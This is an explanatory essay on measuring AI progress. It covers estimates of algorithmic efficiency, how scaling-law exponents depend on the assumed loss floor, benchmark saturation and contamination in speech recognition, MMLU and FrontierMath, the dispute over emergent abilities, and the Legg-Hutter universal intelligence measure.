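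Developers can also train models on text generated by other models, though doing this carelessly can make current systems worse. Another method is to let models learn from their own attempts at tasks in simulations. These methods make the number of tokens a less useful measure of training data, because a billion tokens of worked solutions may teach a model more mathematics than a billion tokens of web pages.

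### Algorithmic efficiency is an inference

In the newsletter article, Ho defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which that requirement has fallen. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations to match an old model, a run of 10^26 operations with the new method counts as 10^27 operations of effective compute.

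Researchers can't measure effective compute directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that they estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that more training compute can't explain, much as economists estimate productivity as the growth in output that more labor and capital can't explain. Any error in measuring the improvement or compute's contribution to it therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress. The method also requires a measure of capability, so growth in effective compute isn't independent evidence of how fast capability grows.

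*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree on roughly three- to fourfold a year, but the published estimates that Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, with about 1.6-fold at a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, so it also counts gains from better data and from imitating stronger models. Imitation can save a lot of compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute.

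Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether efficiency grows by itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, treated efficiency as rising exponentially with time and estimated that it rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho now calls Parker Whitfill's critique of that approach potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". To see where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They could account for less than a tenfold gain.

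Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder level. After extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

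Suppose, using invented exponents, that an old method's error falls as C^(−0.10), where C is training compute, and a new method's falls as C^(−0.15). To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.5, so the efficiency gain is √C. If compute grows fivefold a year, the measured gain grows 2.2-fold a year, even though nobody has invented anything since the new method appeared. A researcher who uses the new method as the baseline would measure no progress. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about real measurements, where progress can look exponential relative to one algorithm and be zero relative to another.

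As Ho notes, their experiments stop at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while their conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, partly because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

If gains in algorithmic efficiency do depend on scale, they will slow when growth in compute slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use them, while ten times the compute raises capability to 10,000. In that case it would be misleading to multiply separate growth rates for hardware and algorithms and extend the result for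 a decade.

### The scaling law, step by step

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its amount of training data or its training compute. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of zero would mean the model predicted every token correctly with certainty.

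No model can get there, because people can finish a sentence in more than one way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, therefore writes the basic law with a floor. With E for the floor, it is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is training compute, A is a positive constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the reducible error (the error above the floor) shrinks. The book treats the formula as a local description of the data because the exponent can differ between ranges of compute.

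To fit the curve, researchers train many models of different sizes and keep the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The formula implies that log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, so on logarithmic axes the reducible error should form a straight line with slope −α. But researchers don't know E and have to estimate it from the same points.

The original study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), avoided the problem by leaving out the floor. It trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted L = (k/C)^0.050, where L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

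Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula had to fail eventually, because language is never fully predictable. They estimated that it would break down at or before about 10^4 petaflop-days (roughly 10^24 operations), where the loss would be about 1.7 nats, though they thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 600 times that figure. By their formula, a model trained with that much compute would have a loss of 1.2 nats, well below what they guessed might be the floor.

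### Why the exponent changed

The Chinchilla study restored the floor on loss and gave model size and data separate terms. Its formula is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and E is the floor, 1.69. Compute is C = 6ND, so with a fixed amount of it, a developer can enlarge the model only by cutting the data. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because a small shift between model size and data then lowers one term by as much as it raises the other. With that split, both terms shrink as C^(−γ) when compute grows, where γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154.

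That is three times Kaplan's exponent, but Ferbach and colleagues point out that Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and Chinchilla's only to the part above the floor. When researchers fit the Chinchilla data without a floor, they get about 0.05 again, so the larger exponent need not reflect a much better way to train models.

The table shows what each fit implies. The GPT-4 figures come from points that Ferbach and colleagues read off a chart in OpenAI's technical report. Where a fit has a floor, the percentages refer to the error above that floor.

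| Fit | Floor | Exponent | Cut from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | none | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000× |
| GPT-4, 2023 | none | 0.067 | 14% | 31,000× |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.92 bits per word | 0.120 | 24% | 320× |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.69 nats per token | 0.154 | 30% | 90× |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 | 1.05 nats per token | 0.074 | 16% | 12,000× |

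The percentage improvement in loss depends on the choice of floor, just as a percentage change in temperature depends on where the scale puts zero. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a random string of tokens to every text. This would raise the loss by a fixed amount, so the same improvement would be a smaller percentage of it, although the models would be no worse at language. They suggest that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure. This favors the Chinchilla version, if the estimate of the floor is right.

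The estimated exponent depends on how the floor is treated. Ferbach and colleagues fitted one set of training runs several times with different limits on the floor and got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that ignoring the floor changes the exponent almost twofold for Pythia, a family of openly available models. Ferbach and colleagues also got a closer fit from a formula with two terms, one that falls quickly at small scales and one that falls slowly at large scales. This formula has a floor of 0.11, and its slow term has an exponent of about 0.03, so ten times the compute reduces that term by about 7 percent. Both formulas fit the existing runs well, but their predictions for much larger runs are very different.

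The recommended way to use extra compute has also changed. For every tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about five times larger and only doubling the data. The Chinchilla rule multiplies both by about 3.2. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the Kaplan recommendation by copying the original settings. It traced the discrepancy to how researchers had counted operations, how slowly they had raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how they had tuned the training procedure.

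Even with these uncertainties, scaling laws have made at least one impressive forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was about loss, though, and Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth curve could hide large changes in what models can do. (Some benchmark scores do jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly.)

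### Error per year

These exponents can be used to convert growth in compute into a yearly fall in loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, total loss falls by 5^(−0.05), or about 8 percent a year, under Kaplan's formula. Under the Chinchilla formula, the reducible error falls 22 percent a year and halves every 2.8 years, but the total loss falls much less. A loss of 2.00, of which 1.69 is the floor, would fall to 1.93 after one year and 1.78 after five.

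A plot of total loss flattens as it nears the floor. A plot of the reciprocal of the reducible error shows exponential growth of 28 percent a year, much slower than the growth in compute. The logarithm of that reciprocal rises in a straight line.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

These laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developers reinforce what worked. These models then use extra compute to reason at length before they reply. Genewein and colleagues write that training after the pretraining stage has begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more.

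As a result, total training compute has become a worse guide to how good a model is. Analyses collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* conclude that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. They also conclude that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. But Ho writes that developers have published too little about compute in these later stages to establish a growth trend, let alone a scaling law as well tested as the one for pretraining.

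Charts of the returns often put compute on a logarithmic axis. Each step along that axis takes ten times as much compute as the one before, though a straight line on the chart can look like steady progress. If accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent with ten times the compute, and to 60 percent with a hundred times, the second ten points require ten times as much additional compute as the first.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a system attempts a problem repeatedly and a reliable checker recognizes a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The system needs about 7 attempts for an even chance of success when p is 10 percent, 69 when it is 1 percent, 693 when it is 0.1 percent and 6,931 when it is 0.01 percent. If a test has ten problems at each level, every tenfold increase in attempts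 lets the system solve about ten more. Real systems do better than this when they learn from failed attempts, and worse when nobody can check the answers.

Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a user with a fixed budget could buy ten times as much compute after a year and solve the next ten problems, then another ten the year after. The score would rise linearly while compute grew exponentially.

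### Linear gains or exponential ones

*From AGI to ASI* allows for linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. If effective compute grows exponentially, capability grows linearly when each equal step requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and exponentially when capability is proportional to compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is the rounded-down product of 1.5-fold growth from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms.

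Diminishing returns are compatible with both linear and exponential progress, though people often treat them as proof that progress is linear. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, tenfold growth in compute each year adds the same amount of capability each year, so progress is linear. If capability instead rises as compute to the power 0.154, the same growth in compute multiplies capability by 1.43 each year, and capability doubles about every two years. Each doubling still takes 90 times as much compute, so returns diminish steeply even though capability grows exponentially.

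Moore's law offers a parallel. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, estimates that sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers. The percentage improvement in chips per researcher fell steadily, even though the number of transistors added per researcher rose.

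The case for the proportional reading is strongest when the work divides easily. With ten times the effective compute, a company can run ten copies of the same translation system and translate ten times as many leaflets. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold, enough to run 10 billion copies for each one running today. But more copies don't make any single copy more capable, and a long proof in which every step depends on the last can't be split among them as easily. Genewein and colleagues also note that adding compute to a brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, where the gains came from searching more cleverly.

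Either way, the pace depends on the inputs continuing to grow. Suppose training budgets leveled off and algorithms stayed the same, while chips improved by 49 percent a year. On the logarithmic reading, progress would still be linear, but at a quarter of its former speed. Under the Chinchilla formula, the reducible error would fall by 6 percent a year instead of 22, and halving it would take 11 years instead of three.

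## How narrow benchmarks saturate, from speech recognition to mathematics

Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but most people want to know whether it can do practical tasks, such as transcribing a phone call or solving a mathematics problem. Benchmarks test this directly, and nearly all have a maximum score. Speech recognition has one of the longest records of systems approaching that maximum.

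### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. Software lines up a machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by people, then counts the words the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the reference has N words, the rate is (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "please send the signed contract to our office by Friday" and the machine writes "please send signed contact to our office by by Friday". It has dropped "the", changed "contract" to "contact" and repeated "by". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30 percent. All three count equally, though only one changes the meaning. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a machine can insert any number of extra words.

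From the 1990s, the best-known test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Callers hesitate and correct themselves, so they are harder to transcribe than someone reading a newspaper aloud. In 1997 Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory put the error rate on Switchboard at 43 percent for machines and 4 percent for people.

### The "human parity" papers

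Two decades later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system, against 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. The researchers had measured human performance again because Lippmann's only source for the 4 percent was a "personal communication". Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and another listened and corrected it. One week the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without mentioning it.

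IBM then measured human performance more carefully. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers with good records listen to each recording three or four times and spend 12 to 14 times its length on the transcript. A senior colleague of the transcribers then checked their work. Both companies also used CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives.

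| Transcriber | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Professionals, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best professional, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400. IBM's three transcribers differed by up to five times as much, even after the checks. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) describes an earlier study that found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for very careful transcription of similar calls and 9.6 percent for quick transcription. Machines had therefore matched people working at an ordinary commercial pace, but not people transcribing very carefully.

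Saon and colleagues also noticed that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, and that their models were very good at memorizing speech patterns. They wrote that human parity on CallHome was still "a distant dream".

### What the score left out

Switchboard callers spoke American English, each on a separate channel, so the score didn't measure how well a system handled foreign accents, a noisy room or several people talking at once.

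It also revealed little about how accuracy differed between groups of Americans. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same phrases.

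Later tests cover a wider range of speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems in figures updated to March 2026. The best system has an average error rate of 5.42 percent on short English clips from eight collections, including meetings, audiobooks and earnings calls. That is close to IBM's 5.5 percent in 2017, but the material is different and much more varied, so the similar figures don't imply a lack of progress. On longer recordings, the lowest error rate is 7.32 percent.

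Conversations among several people are still difficult to transcribe. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 297 recordings in six languages, also counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. The error rate of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 39 percent with two speakers to 111 percent in the group with the most speakers. MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize, a small model built for this task, had error rates of 20 to 35 percent in every language except Thai. The comparison may favor this model, though, because it was used to draft the reference transcripts, which experts then corrected.

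Measured error rates also depend on the scoring software. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a program that handles spelling conventions and compound words separately for each language. Compared with common scoring software, it lowered measured error rates by up to 25 percentage points for the same speech recognition systems.

### Three shapes from one record

IBM's best Switchboard results in three successive years were 8.0, 6.6 and 5.5 percent. The table expresses them in three ways.

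| Year | Accuracy | Error rate | Words per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 12.5 |
| 2016 | 93.4% | 6.6% | 15.2 |
| 2017 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 18.2 |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 points and then by 1.1, so progress seems to be slowing. The error rate fell by about 17 percent each year, a steady exponential decline. The average number of words per error grew by about 20 percent a year, exponential growth with a doubling time of 3.7 years. Three points are far too few to establish any of these curves, but as with the chess program, whether progress appears to be slowing depends on which column we look at.

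Lippmann's 43 percent error rate, although it comes from different recordings, equals 2.3 words per error. From there to IBM's 2015 result, words per error grew by an average of only about 10 percent a year. By this measure, progress had sped up just as accuracy was approaching its limit of 100 percent.

Disagreement among human transcribers puts a practical ceiling on words per error, although the measure has no theoretical limit. Careful transcribers disagree about 4 percent of the time, often over small words and hesitations that are hard to hear. If IBM's pace had continued, the error rate would have fallen to about 1 percent by 2026. Below 4 percent, a machine improves its score partly by predicting what the people who made the reference transcript would have written.

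### Why a capped score levels off

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a series of models takes it whose skill rises by the same amount each year. For simplicity, each model solves every question up to its own level and none beyond. The difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve, with most of them in the middle and a few very easy or very hard. If the models' skill rises by one standard deviation of difficulty each year, they might score 1, 23, 159, 500, 841, 977 and 999.

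The yearly gain grows from 22 questions to 341 and then shrinks back to 22, although skill rises at a constant rate. This pattern comes from how the questions' difficulties are distributed. If they were spread evenly, the score would rise in a straight line and stop at 1,000. If half the questions were easy and half were hard, with nothing in between, the score would rise in two spurts separated by a plateau, and an observer might report a stall followed by a breakthrough.

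Once a model can solve a benchmark's hardest questions, its score stops rising even if its skill keeps improving. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, reached that stage a few years after its release. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Random guessing earns 25 percent, and about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat can't get much above 93 percent. GPT-4 was already 90 percent of the way from 25 to 93.

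A plateau near a benchmark's maximum score is therefore no evidence that AI has stalled. While MMLU scores rose by a few points, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5.

A full score on a narrow benchmark is not evidence of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores almost full marks on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering in September 2026. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking, describes laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models were right about 40 percent of the time, although they had already saturated GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

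### The dispute over emergent abilities

A scoring rule can also produce a sudden jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried AI safety researchers, since a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

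Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers had often created the jump themselves by giving no credit for partly correct answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 60 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, the score rises from 0.6 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. Someone who saw only the score would think the model had suddenly learned to add.

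"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that the improvement of GPT-3 models at arithmetic became smooth when answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. It also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

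Later work found that some jumps are not just products of the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) identified tasks on which models scored at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold and then improved, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one.

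"Mirage" is also too strong a word when the strict rule is the one that matters. A bank, like the hospital with its leaflets, cannot use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the jump is real for the bank.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist days to solve. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

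In July 2025, Wolf reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model on Tier 4 scored 6.3 percent and most leading models scored zero. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* declared the tier saturated. The table shows some of the results in between, with the number of problems calculated from the percentages where necessary.

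| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | original | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | corrected | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

With so few problems, luck affects the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, and eight different problems in total.

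The two versions in the table are a bigger complication. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the final count was 42 percent. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems out of the original 50 in Tier 4.

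The early scores therefore had a hidden ceiling. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, only about 30 of the 48 were available, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions amount to about 60 percent instead of 38. Part of the rise to 88 percent would then come from the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency, reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set but the rankings stayed mostly the same. The errors thus distorted the shape of the curve much more than the ranking of the models.

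The size of the total improvement also depends on the measure used. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the share of problems solved rose 16-fold, the share of failures fell 38-fold, and the odds of success rose 600-fold, from 3:45 to 40:1. If GPT-6 Astra had solved the one remaining problem, the changes in failures and odds would both have been infinite.

By then, Epoch AI had a harder test ready. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none. Computer-checkable proofs can take far more work than an ordinary paper. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved, the written proof was 18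 pages and the computer-checked version was 1.2 million lines.

The same model thus scored 98 percent on one mathematics benchmark and 3 percent on another in the same month.

### How long benchmarks last

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation across 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best's by its standard error to get a number R, then calculated e^(−R²). The result is near 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly separated. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of at least 0.7.

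That count depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model gets 90 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 88. Treated as 100 questions, the test has an index of about 0.8 and counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the same gap is more than four times its standard error and the index is practically zero. When they counted every question instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little.

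Their comparisons by age are less sensitive to this choice. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43 percent were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out an effect.

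People who build benchmarks say that most don't stay useful for long. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host Anson Ho said that most last for months and very good ones for a year or two. Burnham's example of a durable benchmark was GPQA, which came out in late 2023 and lasted about two years. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on FrontierMath, the benchmark's makers expected it to saturate within a year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had saturated by September.

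How long a benchmark lasts depends partly on its range of difficulty, so these short lives don't prove that AI is accelerating. MMLU runs from elementary mathematics to professional law, and models took about five years to saturate it. Tier 4 contains only very hard problems, so models that can solve the easiest may be close to solving the hardest. Designers also tend to pick questions that current models narrowly fail, which are the ones the next generation is most likely to solve.

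### Leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores without making the model more capable. If a model can solve 40 percent of a test unaided and has memorized the answers to a random 30 percent, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 percent. Switchboard had a mild form of the same problem because some voices in its test set were also in the training data.

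OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, so leaked answers could have inflated its models' scores. In the original version of Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 hidden ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar split for GPT-5.2 Pro, 18 percent and 50 percent. The hidden problems may simply be easier, but leaked answers would have had the opposite effect, raising scores on the problems OpenAI could see.

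Computer security is a more worrying case. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's announcement, notes that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have remembered those vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder, and the two scores alone can't show how much each effect contributed to the drop.

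Contamination and faulty questions can occur together. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some checks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. Faulty checks lower scores and contamination raises them, so scores on such a benchmark can plateau whether or not models are still improving.

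### The cost of harder tests

Burnham describes the classic reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within a few hours. He considers this format obsolete and proposes giving up at least one of its features. Designers can add pictures, lengthen the tasks, accept answers that need human judgment to grade, or set problems that no human has solved, though he concedes that all of these options take more time and money.

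Longer tasks are expensive because people have to be timed doing them. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000 in wages, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do them.

One way around this is to use tasks whose difficulty designers can raise almost without limit. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI did this with MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The programs can range from a few lines to the largest ever written. But Adamczewski said on the podcast that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Burnham didn't think the effort was wasted, because people still learn something new from a benchmark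 that is already saturated when it is released.

Unsolved problems need no answer key or human baseline, but running models on them is expensive. One pass through the 68 Erdős problems cost Epoch AI about $20,000. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts with larger budgets, which don't count toward the official score. After more than $220,000 in spending, the model had solved five problems (7 percent), up from two (3 percent).

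## Attempts to define general intelligence so that it can be measured

No single benchmark can show how capable a system is overall, so several researchers have tried to define general intelligence directly, in a way that others could check.

An operational definition specifies a procedure that produces a number or a verdict. For example, a mineral is harder than any mineral it can scratch. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in this way, as whatever intelligence tests measure. His definition produces a number but doesn't specify which tests to use.

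In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a machine passes if judges who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. But the result depends on the judges. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a contest in which a human failed because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

IQ tests give more stable results, but they compare each person with a population whose average score is set at 100. If everyone became twice as able and psychologists updated the test, the average would still be 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because machines may differ enormously from each other and keep changing.

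### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an agent that notices can earn more than one that doesn't.

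The formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. V, which never exceeds 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A sequence of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the sequence.

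Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The weights can't all be equal, because the total over infinitely many environments would then be infinite. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

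On this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence, because chess is only one environment and carries little weight. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it can get some reward in almost any environment.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to favor simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the few below that level determines almost the entire score. If the work people care about is complex, the score may be a poor measure of how well a system does it.

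No computer can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness took up the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) but warned that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

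The formula therefore gives no number for today's language models. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it only as a loose guide to what "more intelligent" means. They add that the theory describes learning algorithms, so the fair comparison would be with a language model's design and training method, not with the finished model.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its language, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealized computer that fixes the language. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a million-fold. If a language had a one-letter command for the game of chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and Deep Blue would score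 as highly intelligent.

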